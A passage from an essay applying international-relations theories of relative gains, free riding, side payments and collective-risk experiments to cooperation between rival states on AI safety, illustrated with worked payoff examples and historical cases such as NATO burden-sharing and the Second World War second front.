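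Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, questioned two other assumptions. He argued that states compare gains in percentages rather than units, and that new states now usually appear when an old one breaks up. On these assumptions, concern about relative gains can keep hindering cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states grows.

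Suppose two states each have 1,000 units of capability and sign a deal that gives each of them 20. Both grow by 2%. Now suppose the second state splits into two states of 500 units each, and the first signs the same deal with one of them. The first state still grows by 2%, but its partner grows by 4%. The break-up added a state to the system, but it also created a partner against which the larger state loses ground proportionally, even though both gain 20 units.

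The part about break-ups has little bearing on AI, where new competitors would appear by catching up. The point about percentages is more relevant. If the leader has 100 units of technical knowledge and its rival has 50, giving each 5 new units increases the leader's knowledge by 5% and the rival's by 10%. The leader can therefore lose ground in percentage terms through an exchange that looks even, and a lead measured in months may feel especially easy to lose.

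### Whether a gain can become force

Waltz's question reflects a worry about what a partner will do with its larger share, since a richer state can build schools or buy weapons. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a page for students, explains that a state might prefer no trade to a very uneven trade deal because the other side could spend its surplus on its army.

Powell built his 1991 article on absolute and relative gains around this mechanism. The states in his model care only about their own economic welfare, so their k is 0 in Grieco's formula. They choose their trade policies in the first period. In the second, each can attack the other, and the state that gained more in the first period is more likely to win. Cooperation can collapse when the cost of fighting is low enough for force to be a real option, because a state that gains less in the first period may lose everything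 in the second. If that cost is high, the same states can cooperate even if one gains more.

A simplified version of the AI agreement illustrates this. In the first period, A gains 10 and B gains 30. In the second, each state holds assets worth 100. If B attacks, the winner takes all 200 and each side bears the cost of the war. Without the agreement, the two are equally strong and B has a 50% chance of winning. Attacking would give B an expected 100 minus the cost of the war, while peace would give it a certain 100, so it does not attack. With the agreement, B's extra knowledge raises its chance of winning to 60% and its expected payoff from attacking to 120 minus the cost.

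If each side would lose 30 by fighting, attacking would leave B with 90, so B keeps the peace and A can take its gain of 10 without worrying about B's larger one. If each side would lose only 5, attacking would leave B with 115, so B would attack. A could then expect 40% of 200, minus 5, which is 75 instead of the 100 it would have kept in peace. That loss of 25 outweighs the gain of 10, so A refuses the agreement.

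B might not need to fight. Once its threat is credible, it could demand 15 of A's assets and end up as well off as if it had gone to war. Even if A handed over the 15 and avoided war, it would have been better off without the agreement. An observer who saw A reject the agreement might conclude that A had a k of about 1, although A cared only about how much it would end up with.

This is why *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* describes the old debate as confusing causes with effects. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they explain differences in its behaviour by differences in its market. Powell thinks scholars of international relations should treat states the same way. A theory should explain why states are sensitive to relative gains, and arguing over whether they simply are cannot settle the debate.

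In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons states are sensitive to relative gains. For example, a state might fear dependence on a richer partner even if it did not expect an attack. Powell's reply addressed whether to explain states' behaviour by what they want or by the constraints they face. The second approach is more useful for AI policy because governments have more influence over the cost of an attack, or what a joint project reveals, than over a rival's basic desires.

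Powell's condition gives mixed results for the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so a major war would be ruinous, and a modest technical advantage would hardly make it attractive. That suggests a low k. But cyberattacks take far fewer resources than invasions, and a state can use them without expecting nuclear retaliation. If leaders also believe that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, they may expect AI to let a state defeat its rival with smaller losses, and so fear even a small lead by the other side.

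k should therefore also vary from one measure to another. Telling a rival about a power grid accident may give it little it could use in a conflict, apart from a hint about where the grid is weak. Sharing a method that makes models both safer and more capable gives it much more. A government could agree to report accidents but refuse to share the method without changing how it regards its rival.

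Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, extends the argument by assuming that military strength matters in peacetime. Two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms deter attack and also influence how they settle disputes over other issues. Both would save money by limiting the competition, but if one state disarms too far, the other will do better by attacking. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

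Arming then tightens this constraint. Suppose peace is worth 100 to a state and attacking its rival is worth 95, so it prefers peace. If it must spend 10 on weapons for as long as the rivalry lasts, peace is worth only 90, and attacking looks better because victory would end the expense. Its rival must then arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too. In Fearon's model, these costs arise because deterrence is expensive, whether or not the states are uncertain about each other's wish to expand. The usual account, the security dilemma, attributes arms races to that uncertainty.

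An AI race could add to this in a way that ordinary weapons do not. If each side believes that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, it expects continued rivalry to make it less safe as well as use up money. Peace is then worth less, and an early strike on the other side's data centres, which Katzke and Futerman already consider a danger, becomes more tempting. Both states would also have more to gain from slowing down together. Fearon's limit would still apply, because neither state could safely slow down so much that its rival could break the agreement and build a decisive lead before it had time to respond.

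## The case that free riding is the larger obstacle

A state may do nothing about a common threat even if it doesn't care about its rival's gains. In the equal example, the two states together would get 10 units from a safety measure that costs 6, but each compares the cost only with its own benefit of 5.

The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Part of the benefit of a public good goes to people who did not contribute to it, so people who decide separately provide too little of it. The problem tends to get worse as the group grows. In the example, A receives half of the benefit of its measure. If ten equally exposed states faced the danger, the measure would be worth 50 to them together but still only 5 to A. Olson thought this was why governments collect taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership.

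A larger number of states therefore makes A less worried about B's relative gains, as Snidal described, but worsens free riding because A has more states to leave the work to. Free riding should be a milder problem between two large states than among two hundred, since each of the two receives a big share of the benefit and can more easily tell when the other has done nothing.

### Who pays in an alliance

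In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser applied this logic to states that share an enemy. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for military forces but value them differently. The numbers below are invented. Each army division costs 6, and each additional one is worth less than the one before.

| Division | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis |
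|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 14 | 7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2.5 |

On its own, Big Atlantis would raise three divisions and Little Atlantis two. Once they are allies, every division protects both, so they share five and start disbanding some. When three are left, Little Atlantis can save 6 by disbanding one that is worth only 4 to it. Big Atlantis then replaces it, because a third division is worth 8 to Big Atlantis. This continues until Big Atlantis provides all three, paying the whole cost for two-thirds of the benefit.

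The allies also end up with too few divisions. A fourth would cost 6 and be worth 7.5 to the two together, but neither will buy it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser propose splitting the cost of each extra unit in proportion to what each ally gains from it. Big Atlantis would then pay 4 for the fourth division and Little Atlantis 2. In *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, Chen and Zeckhauser (2018) propose a related solution in which states with less at stake contribute a little instead of nothing.

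An ally may value defence more because it is richer, closer to the enemy or more hostile to the enemy's ideology. Olson and Zeckhauser expected such an ally to bear a larger share of the costs than it received of the benefits. It cannot easily bargain for a smaller share, because it would suffer most if it carried out a threat to stop contributing. A government that threatened to stop testing its AI models until its rival tested more would face the same problem.

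Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception for all-out war, in which a state may value defence so much that it does not cut its own effort when an ally does more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. This gives some support to the idea that a grave enough threat changes how states behave.

However, the exception covers only how allies divide the burden, and their total effort can still be too small. If each state would lose 200 units in an AI catastrophe, A takes the original safety measure whatever B does. But A will not give up another 6 units for a measure that cuts the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because that cut is worth only 4 units to A, even though it is worth 8 to the two states together. A greater danger makes states do more, but still less than would be best for them jointly.

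### The evidence from NATO

The European members of NATO were much closer to the Soviet army than the United States was, so they might have been expected to make the greater effort. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1964 show a different pattern. These are seven of the fourteen countries in their data:

| Country | National income (GNP, billions of dollars) | Share spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
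| United States | 569.0 | 9.0% |
| West Germany | 88.9 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0% |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1% |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3% |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7% |

Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between a country's income and the share it spent on defence was 0.49. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Excluding Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola, raises the correlation to about 0.73.

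Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, doubt that such figures show free riding. The United States, unlike Denmark, has military interests all over the world, so it would probably spend a larger share of its income on defence even without NATO. The pattern also faded, and they cite Sandler and Forbes, who found a correlation of only 0.10 for 1975.

Plümper and Neumayer therefore looked at how fast spending grew between 1956 and 1988. They estimated how strongly each of twelve smaller allies responded when American spending grew, and when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They counted an ally as a free rider if the two responses added up to less than 1. West Germany scored 0.63, Norway 0.51 and Britain −0.36. Only Portugal, at 1.12, was clearly not a free rider, though some further checks left it unclear whether West Germany was one.

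This is a demanding standard, since an ally that kept its spending steady while the superpowers raced to arm would count as a free rider. The comparison between allies is more informative. Plümper and Neumayer found no link between free riding and the size of an ally's economy, which contradicts half of the original theory. But when they excluded Portugal, they found that the allies nearest to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, free rode less. This is modest evidence because only eleven countries remained, but it suggests that an ally's closeness to the danger matters more than the size of its economy.

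The argument over shares continues, and in 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim for 5% of GDP on defence and related spending by 2035.

### Passing the buck

States threatened by an aggressor may each leave the job of resisting it to the others, which scholars call buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two motives for it. A state may want to avoid the burden of resisting, or it may expect to end up stronger while the others exhaust each other. Only the first is free riding in the ordinary sense, since the second is a concern about relative gains.

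Both motives were present in the 1930s, and Hitler was able to take over countries one at a time. When he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to the finish. Stalin announced in 1939 that his country would not take risks on other countries' behalf.

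In 1914 the continental powers had instead rushed to their allies' aid. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to leaders' beliefs about war. Before 1914 leaders expected quick victories, so they feared that an ally left alone might collapse before help arrived. After years of trench warfare they expected attackers to make slow progress, and thought they could safely wait. They were wrong both times, because defence had the advantage in 1914 and conditions favoured attackers much more by the late 1930s.

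The 1930s fit the common-threat hypothesis poorly. Germany endangered several states, yet they did not unite in time, partly because each thought it could safely let another go first. Governments that expect AI dangers to develop slowly, with plenty of warning, have a similar reason to wait.

Waltz argued that two superpowers cannot pass the buck, because no smaller state could stand up to the opposing superpower. His argument depends on each superpower being the threat the other has to deal with, so it does not apply to an AI accident, where each rival can hope the other will do the work of prevention.

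### How the states' efforts combine

The temptation to free ride also depends on how states' efforts combine. In the equal example, they add up. The stag hunt is a weakest-link problem, in which the less careful state sets the level of safety for both. In a best-shot problem, the best single effort serves everyone and lesser efforts add nothing. For example, one successful vaccine formula can protect every country.

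Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding in weakest-link problems and the most in best-shot problems. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this. A player who shirks in a weakest-link problem lowers its own protection too, so it cannot rely on the other's effort. In a best-shot problem, one player's success leaves the other with no reason to try.

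Containing dangerous AI is close to a weakest-link problem because a system that escapes from either country could harm both, but one country's precautions usually still help. Suppose a laboratory in A and another in B each have a 10% chance of losing control of a system, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one escape is 19%. If A halves its own risk, the total falls to 14.5%. If B's risk were 90%, halving A's risk would only reduce the total from 91% to 90.5%. A gains less from its own precautions the more careless B is, so it needs evidence that B is taking precautions more than it needs a rule against free riders.

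Safety research looks more like a best-shot problem. If scientists in one country found and published a reliable way to tell when a model was hiding its abilities, developers everywhere could use it. Suppose such a project would cost 6 and be worth 10 to each state. Either state would pay for it alone if it had to, but would rather wait for the other to pay. If the project cost 12, neither would pay alone, although both would gain by splitting the cost. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, gives the general rule that states face a prisoner's dilemma over goods of this kind unless the benefit to one of them exceeds the whole cost.

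Research does not fit this type perfectly, since many discoveries build on partial results from several teams. A discovery also reduces the danger only where developers apply it, so the least careful developer matters again at that stage.

Each incident warning mostly adds to the value of the rest, because it can describe a failure that other states have not yet seen. The unusual drawback is that the state that sends a report learns nothing from it. If sending a report harms A by 1 unit, through embarrassment, and benefits B by 5, A has no selfish reason to send it. But A can refuse to send more until B sends some of its own, and if they trade reports one for one, each gains 4. No state can withhold the benefits of a safer world from B in the same way. Rivals may therefore find it easier to exchange warnings than the weak incentive to send a single report suggests.

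Some safety work also has domestic benefits, which can make it worth doing alone. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that allies free ride less when their armies serve national purposes as well as common ones. In the equal example, if testing its models also spared A's citizens 2 units of harm from ordinary accidents, testing would be worth 7 to A and cost 6, so A would test even if B did nothing.

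### The dispute over climate policy

Climate change is the standard example of free riding between states, but Aklin and Mildenberger's *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018) found that the evidence for this theory is weak given how influential it is. Drawing on statistics, archives and interviews, they argue that climate politics is mainly a conflict over who gains and who loses. Much of that conflict takes place inside countries. A carbon tax hurts coal companies and helps wind turbine makers, so a government's policy may depend on which of them has more influence.

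They reasoned that if free riding were the main problem, states would match one another's cuts, and would do little without an agreement to restrain free riders. They found that states' behaviour fitted neither expectation.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither of these things, so the tests reveal little about free riding. The examples above support their argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, A holds back whatever B does, so it does not match B's effort. Big Atlantis raises three divisions without any agreement about who should pay. A country that cuts its emissions alone may still cut less than it would if it counted the benefit to other countries.

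Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their conclusion in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg's point seems logically right, but it also weakens the case for the free-riding view, because a government's inaction is not much evidence for a theory that is compatible with both action and inaction.

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested whether countries do less when others do more, as they should if other countries' cuts make a further cut less valuable. In data on climate laws in about 200 countries from 1990 to 2024, he found that countries tended to pass more laws, not fewer, after others had passed more the year before, even after he allowed for each country's own trend. He found the same pattern in the strictness of policy across smaller groups of countries.

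Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other whether green policies pay off. He does not treat the correlations as proof of cause, and he accepts that governments are also tempted to free ride. Countries could copy one another and still all do too little.

The same forces could operate in AI policy. If the companies that would pay for testing have a lot of influence, a government may treat a cost of 6 as though it were 12. It would then refuse to act even in the stag hunt, where joint action is worth 10, whatever its rival promised. Learning could help, though. If A saw that testing had cost B's developers only 4, A would have reason to start testing on its own, because the measure is worth 5 to it.

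### Telling the motives apart

A free rider is glad when its partner does more and does not mind what the partner gains. A state that cares about relative gains may also be glad to see its rival bear a cost, but it objects if the rival comes out stronger. The two would therefore respond differently to a partner's offer to pay for everything. Suppose B offers to pay for a joint safety project that is worth 10 to A, but B would still finish 15 ahead of A because of what its engineers would learn. A free rider accepts because it gets 10 for nothing. A state with a k of 1 refuses because 10 − 15 = −5.

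| | If the common threat overrides rivalry | If relative gains matter most | If free riding is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner makes a bigger effort** | The state joins in | It welcomes the partner's costs but not any added strength | It welcomes the effort and may do less itself |
| **The partner gains more from a deal** | It signs if the deal makes it much safer | It minds, and may refuse | It does not mind |
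| **What makes it readier to act** | Greater fear of the danger | A more even division of the gains | Losing the benefits if it does not pay |

Some scholars combine concerns about relative gains and free riding by treating agreements as discriminatory clubs, whose members share certain benefits and exclude other states. Members then care about who joins, and compare what each gains after subtracting its contribution.

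In the model in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), a leading state decides how much to demand of its partners, which then choose their contributions. Members can shut out free riders, though doing so also has a downside for them. A very powerful leader forms a small group that contributes a lot, while a weaker leader forms a larger group that contributes less. Higher demands drive away the less committed states, so the group has to trade depth of cooperation against breadth of membership.

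Stone and colleagues note that exclusion does not work for climate change, because nobody can confine the benefit of lower emissions to the states that made the cuts. A lower risk of AI catastrophe would also benefit states that did nothing to reduce it, but a club could still restrict access to testing methods, incident reports or computing power. A government could use these restrictions against states that do not contribute, or against a rival that would gain too much. Excluding B because it would gain too much might protect A's lead, but it would not make B's laboratories safer, and an accident in one of them could still harm every member of the club.

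## What changes when one state is more exposed

In the example so far, each state would lose 100 units in an AI catastrophe. Suppose instead that A would lose 70 and B would lose 130. A safety measure still costs 6 and still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but it is now worth 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 to A and 0.05 × 130 = 6.5 to B.

| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
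| **A acts** | A gets 1, B gets 7 | A gets −2.5, B gets 6.5 |
| **A does not act** | A gets 3.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever the other state does, A still does better by holding back, but B now does better by acting, because its own measure brings it 6.5 and costs 6. So B acts alone and gains 0.5, while A free rides, like Little Atlantis in Olson and Zeckhauser's alliance, and gains 3.5. Neither state acted when both stood to lose 100, so the unequal losses have made both safer.

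The two states would gain 8 in total if both acted, compared with 4 when B acts alone. But A would get only 1 of the 8, so it prefers to free ride. B cannot easily persuade A to act by threatening to stop, because B would lose 0.5 a year if it stopped.

### When the gap in gains matters

If both states act, A gains 1 and B gains 7, so under Grieco's formula the joint deal is worth 1 − 6k to A. If B acts alone, it gains 0.5 and A gains 3.5, so acting alone is worth 0.5 − 3k to B. Both values are negative once k exceeds 1/6, so A prefers no action to the joint deal, B won't act alone, and neither state acts. The limit is the same for both states only because of the numbers in this example.

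With equal exposure, the joint deal left no gap. Now a k of 0.2 is enough to make A oppose it. Repeating the game doesn't help, since A no longer wants the outcome that repetition would protect.

The gap of 6 arises because B would lose 60 units more than A in a catastrophe, and joint action makes a catastrophe 10 percentage points less likely. By agreeing, A gives up a 10% chance that B would fall a further 60 units behind. If A refuses the deal for this reason, it is treating the danger partly as an opportunity, even though it would lose 70 units itself in a catastrophe.

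Such a gap may worry a state less than a gap in technology would, because the extra gains are harder to turn into the force that matters in Powell's model. B's extra 6 units are a lower risk of failure in hospitals and power stations it already owns. That would help B in a war, but much less directly than new weapons would.

### How a side payment can close the gap

Suppose both states act and B pays A a sum t. A then gains 1 + t and B gains 7 − t. With k = 1, the deal is worth 3t − 5 to A and 13 − 3t to B. If the alternative is no action, A will accept any payment of at least 5/3 and B will pay up to 13/3. If B pays 3, each state gains 4.

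The range depends on k, partly because k determines what happens if the talks fail.

| k | What happens without a deal | Least A accepts | Most B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B acts alone | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | Neither acts | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| 10 | Neither acts | 2.81 | 3.19 |

If neither state cares about the gap, A can hold out for at least 2.5 because it knows that B will act anyway. If both have a k of 1, B would rather do nothing than work alone for A's benefit. A can no longer count on a free ride, so it settles for less. Concern about relative gains therefore makes the exposed state's threat to do nothing more believable, but also makes that state less willing to contribute. Lieshout was right that the starting point matters, and here it changes with k.

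A payment of 3 works however large k is, because it splits the total of 8 equally and so reduces the gap that k multiplies to zero. An equal split would likewise make any deal with a positive total gain acceptable to both states, provided they can transfer gains freely. Concern about relative gains can therefore block such a deal only if something prevents compensation. The states may be unable to pay each other or to make sure that the other keeps its side of the bargain, or the payment may itself make the recipient more dangerous.

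Fearon reached a similar conclusion in his 1998 article. He argued that relative gains block a useful deal only when the states cannot promise not to exploit a later advantage and cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. Such a division need not be equal. Fearon complained that the realists had never explained when the second condition holds. According to Fearon, Grieco answered that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was "implausible" to expect them to settle the matter routinely by bargaining. Grieco's reply is a fair description of what happens, but it does not explain why rivals so often fail to make a payment that would benefit both.

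Governments do make side payments to each other. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies after a complaint from Brazil, and the United States kept the subsidies but agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, uses this case to illustrate a model in which one state proposes both a policy and a payment. If the states know each other's preferences and can pay freely, they choose the policy with the largest total benefit, and power affects only who pays whom and how much. In the example where k is 0, both states would take the safety measure whichever of them could make a final offer, but B would pay just over 2.5 if it made the offer and just under 6.5 if A did.

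### Why rivals may fail to compensate each other

A government may be unable to pay a rival because its own public would not accept it. Even if it can, the two sides have to agree on how exposed each of them is, and both have a reason to play down the danger they share. B wants to look less exposed than it is so that it can pay less, and A wants to look less exposed so that B has to pay more to win it over.

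Kennard and colleagues show how hidden information of this kind can prevent a deal. If a state does not know how much its partner values an agreement, it may propose terms that only an eager partner would accept, and the talks fail if the partner is less eager. When a state is unsure how well its partner would do without a deal, the option of making side payments often makes agreement more likely, but it can also make it less likely.

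Enforcement is difficult because one side usually has to go first. If B pays 3 in advance and A then does nothing, A ends up with 6.5 and B with −2.5. If A acts first and B doesn't pay, A ends up with 1 instead of the 3.5 it could have had by free riding. Suppose the two states instead divide the work into ten equal parts, and B pays 0.3 as A completes each one. Each part costs A 0.6 and makes A safer by 0.35, so a missed payment leaves A only 0.25 worse off than if it had skipped that part.

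Ethan Kapstein comes to a similar view in *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025). According to *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*, a summary from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, where he teaches, both sides are more likely to keep to a side payment that imposes little political and economic burden. Kapstein recommends thinking of side payments as a continuing flow, because a state may need a reason to stay in an agreement as well as to join it. Industrial countries have paid poorer ones billions less for climate action than they promised, even though the two groups were not military rivals.

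Even enforceable agreements can fail to prevent conflict. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports a laboratory game in which one player could offer another a payment to avoid a costly contest. Binding offers reduced conflict, as theory predicted, but 30% of the players who received one turned it down, even though the offers were more equal than theory predicted. Some people will evidently risk a loss rather than accept a settlement they dislike, even when their opponent is a stranger.

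The form of compensation matters most when the two states are rivals. Suppose B gives A advanced chips worth 3 units. Each state now gains 4, so the deal is even by Grieco's formula. But B's gain is a lower risk of disaster, which it cannot use against A, while A's gain includes chips that might help it build weapons against B. The deal could therefore give A a military advantage even though the gains are equal. Paying in money reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because A can spend the money on its army.

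Kennard and colleagues find that side payments can make up for moderate shifts in power between two states. If the shift requires a larger payment than one of them can afford, the states settle for a worse policy. If the shift is larger still, they fight. For AI safety, this favours payments that have little effect outside the agreement. For instance, B might pay for independent testers to work in A's laboratories, or make a concession in a dispute with no military importance.

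### What environmental treaties show

Political scientists have used pollution to test whether more exposed states push harder for joint action. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) sorted states by their ecological vulnerability and the cost of cutting their pollution.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of action** | Bystander | Pusher |
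| **High cost of action** | Dragger | Intermediate |

They expected pushers to demand strict international rules and draggers to resist them, with the other two groups in between. In the unequal example, each measure costs both states the same but protects B more, so B has more reason to push.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested this on two agreements from the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in spray cans and refrigerators and destroy the ozone layer. The Helsinki Protocol committed its members to a 30% cut in sulphur emissions, a cause of acid rain. They compared costs as a share of each country's national income.

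Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) report in *National Self-interest* that the predictions largely held for the ozone layer. For acid rain they held only for the pushers, and most other countries did little whatever their category. In Britain, the environment department was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain's vulnerability and costs were the same for both, so those two factors alone cannot explain the decision.

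Ian Rowlands tried the same approach on climate policy in 1995. He predicted whether each of 24 countries would promote an agreement, resist it or stay passive, and 11 behaved as he expected. Random guessing among the three responses would get about eight right, so this is weak support for the theory. Rowlands thought the theory might still be useful, and his measures of vulnerability, such as the impact of rising seas, were necessarily rough.

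The clearest lesson may be that states accept stricter safety measures when those measures cost less. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries accepted stricter rules on CFCs as substitutes became cheaper. West Germany announced a rapid phase-out after its government concluded that alternatives for nearly all uses were close to commercially viable. Likewise, if a better testing method cut the cost of the safety measure from 6 to 3, the measure would be worth more to A than it cost, and A would adopt it without being paid.

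But A would do so only if it cared very little about relative gains. Its own measure would give A a net gain of 0.5 and B a gain of 6.5, so A would still hold back if its k were above 1/12. Reducing the cost of safety measures is therefore a better remedy for free riding than for rivalry.

Exposed states have also paid the states where their environmental problems originate. Finland was willing to pay to control pollution in neighbouring parts of Russia because that pollution damaged Finland's environment. Finland was not competing with Russia for power, though, and cleaner Russian factories posed no threat to it.

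Beliefs about exposure can change policy as much as exposure itself. West Germany changed its position on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it had damaged their own forests. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that China would likewise favour larger emission cuts if it came to see its low-lying coasts as more vulnerable. If A believed it would lose 70 but would actually lose 130, evidence of the larger loss could do more than money to bring it into the deal.

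### Experiments with unequal players

Economists and biologists have studied shared danger in the laboratory with a game called the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes their design. Each of six players received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it.

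An equal share of the target was €20, or €2 a round. It was well worth paying when the risk was 90%, since a player who contributed nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep only €4 of the original €40. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target at that risk, and most groups failed overall. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that most groups missed by a small margin. This is the worst result, because the players had paid nearly enough and still faced the loss.

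The players in this baseline all had the same amount of money and faced the same risk. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Tavoni and colleagues (2011) made some players richer than others by requiring three players to pay €4 in each of the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. The players then had seven rounds to reach the same target of €120, with a 50% risk of loss if they failed. In some groups, players could also announce how much they intended to contribute.

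| | Groups that succeeded without announcements | Groups that succeeded with announcements |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal players** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, a difference of one or two groups could easily be chance. The largest difference, from two successes to six, suggests that talking helps most when the players are unequal, perhaps because they then have no obvious fair share to guide them. A London School of Economics article compares the announcements to countries' public pledges. Promises may help people coordinate even when, as in this experiment, they are not binding.

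Groups with unequal wealth can still succeed, but the inequality can lead to an unfair division of the work. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the six players received between €20 and €60 each, and poorer players contributed a larger share of what they had. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that the poor contributed disproportionately.

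An experiment at the Nuffield Centre for Experimental Social Sciences in Oxford, published in 2013, varied both wealth and exposure to risk. Cooperation collapsed when the poorer players also faced a greater risk. The richer players, who were less at risk, contributed a smaller proportion of their money. A faces the same temptation to contribute less in the example, but the safer players in the experiment also had more money, so the result does not show what unequal risk would do alone.

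*Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) varied only the risk and kept wealth equal, but its players were computer programs that learned from their payoffs. The study repeatedly drew groups of six from 200 of these learners. Each learner gave either a tenth of its wealth or nothing. If at least three members of a group gave, all six were safe. Otherwise, each might lose 70% of what it had left.

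Half of the learners faced a higher risk than the other half, while the average risk stayed at 50%. As the difference widened, fewer groups succeeded, because the low-risk learners cut their contributions by more than the high-risk learners raised theirs. Success fell most steeply when the low-risk half faced no risk. But it hardly changed when the two halves faced risks only 10 percentage points above and below the average, as long as that average was at least 30%.

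Inequality led to more action in the example but not in these simulations, because equal players would have behaved differently in the two cases. In the example, equal states did nothing, so A had no effort to withdraw, and B's greater exposure made it act. If each state would instead lose 130 in a catastrophe, each would act on its own, because its measure would be worth 6.5. If the losses were then changed to 70 for A and 190 for B, A would stop acting and the number of measures would fall from two to one. Unequal exposure therefore does the most harm where states would otherwise cooperate.

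Merhej and colleagues also limited each learner to a fixed contribution, so a high-risk learner could give more often but not more at a time. A state with a lot to lose can usually make a larger contribution. The researchers point out that players behave the same way whether their risks really differ or they only think so. Better information can help if the difference is imaginary. For real differences, they suggest contracts that let the exposed players reward the others, much like B's payment to A.

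The human experiments are a weak test of Grieco's argument because the players had no security reason to care who gained more. Most were students or other volunteers with no history of conflict, and no one could use the euros they kept to harm another player after the game. The experiments do show that inequality can damage cooperation even without rivalry, so a government cannot assume its rival is seeking an advantage whenever the two fail to agree.

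The players also knew the target, the probability of disaster and what everyone else had contributed, none of which governments can be sure of when the danger is AI. But unlike the players, governments have years to negotiate and can offer concessions on other matters. It is hard to say whether rival states would do better or worse overall.

### The dispute over a second front

In the Second World War, rival states fought a common enemy and suffered very unequal losses. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Soviets fought on the same side as Britain and later the United States, despite years of hostility between the communist and capitalist governments. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war, compared with about 450,000 Britons and a little over 400,000 Americans.

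The Red Army faced most of the German army, and from July 1941 Stalin pressed Churchill to invade northern France to force Germany to move troops west. In June 1942 the Allies announced that they had reached a full understanding on the urgent need for a second front that year, though Churchill privately told the Soviet foreign minister that he could not promise one. British and American troops landed in North Africa instead. When Stalin learned in June 1943 that the invasion of France would have to wait until 1944, he protested angrily and withdrew his ambassadors from London and Washington. The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944.

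Stalin suspected that his allies wanted Germany and the Soviet Union to wear each other out. Some Western politicians did think this way. In June 1941 Harry Truman, then a senator, suggested that the United States help whichever side was losing, so that they would kill as many of each other as possible, though he did not want Hitler to win. A makes the same calculation in the unequal example, where a disaster that hurts its rival more has some appeal.

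Britain and the United States also had ordinary reasons to wait. Delay spared their own soldiers, which is free riding. An early invasion might also have failed, because they were short of landing craft, and when about 6,000 Allied troops raided the French port of Dieppe in August 1942, more than half were killed, wounded or captured. American generals wanted to invade early, while British leaders resisted. Both countries had reason to fear Soviet power, so their disagreement suggests that military risk mattered at least as much as a wish to weaken Stalin.

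American aid is also hard to reconcile with a policy of letting the war weaken the Soviet Union. The United States sent it supplies worth about $11 billion, including some 400,000 trucks and jeeps that helped the Red Army advance. This aid went from the safer state to the exposed one, the reverse of the payment in the example, because the United States could send trucks sooner than it could land an army. Stalin had little choice but to keep fighting, yet his allies feared that he might make a separate peace, and their fear gave him more leverage than B has.

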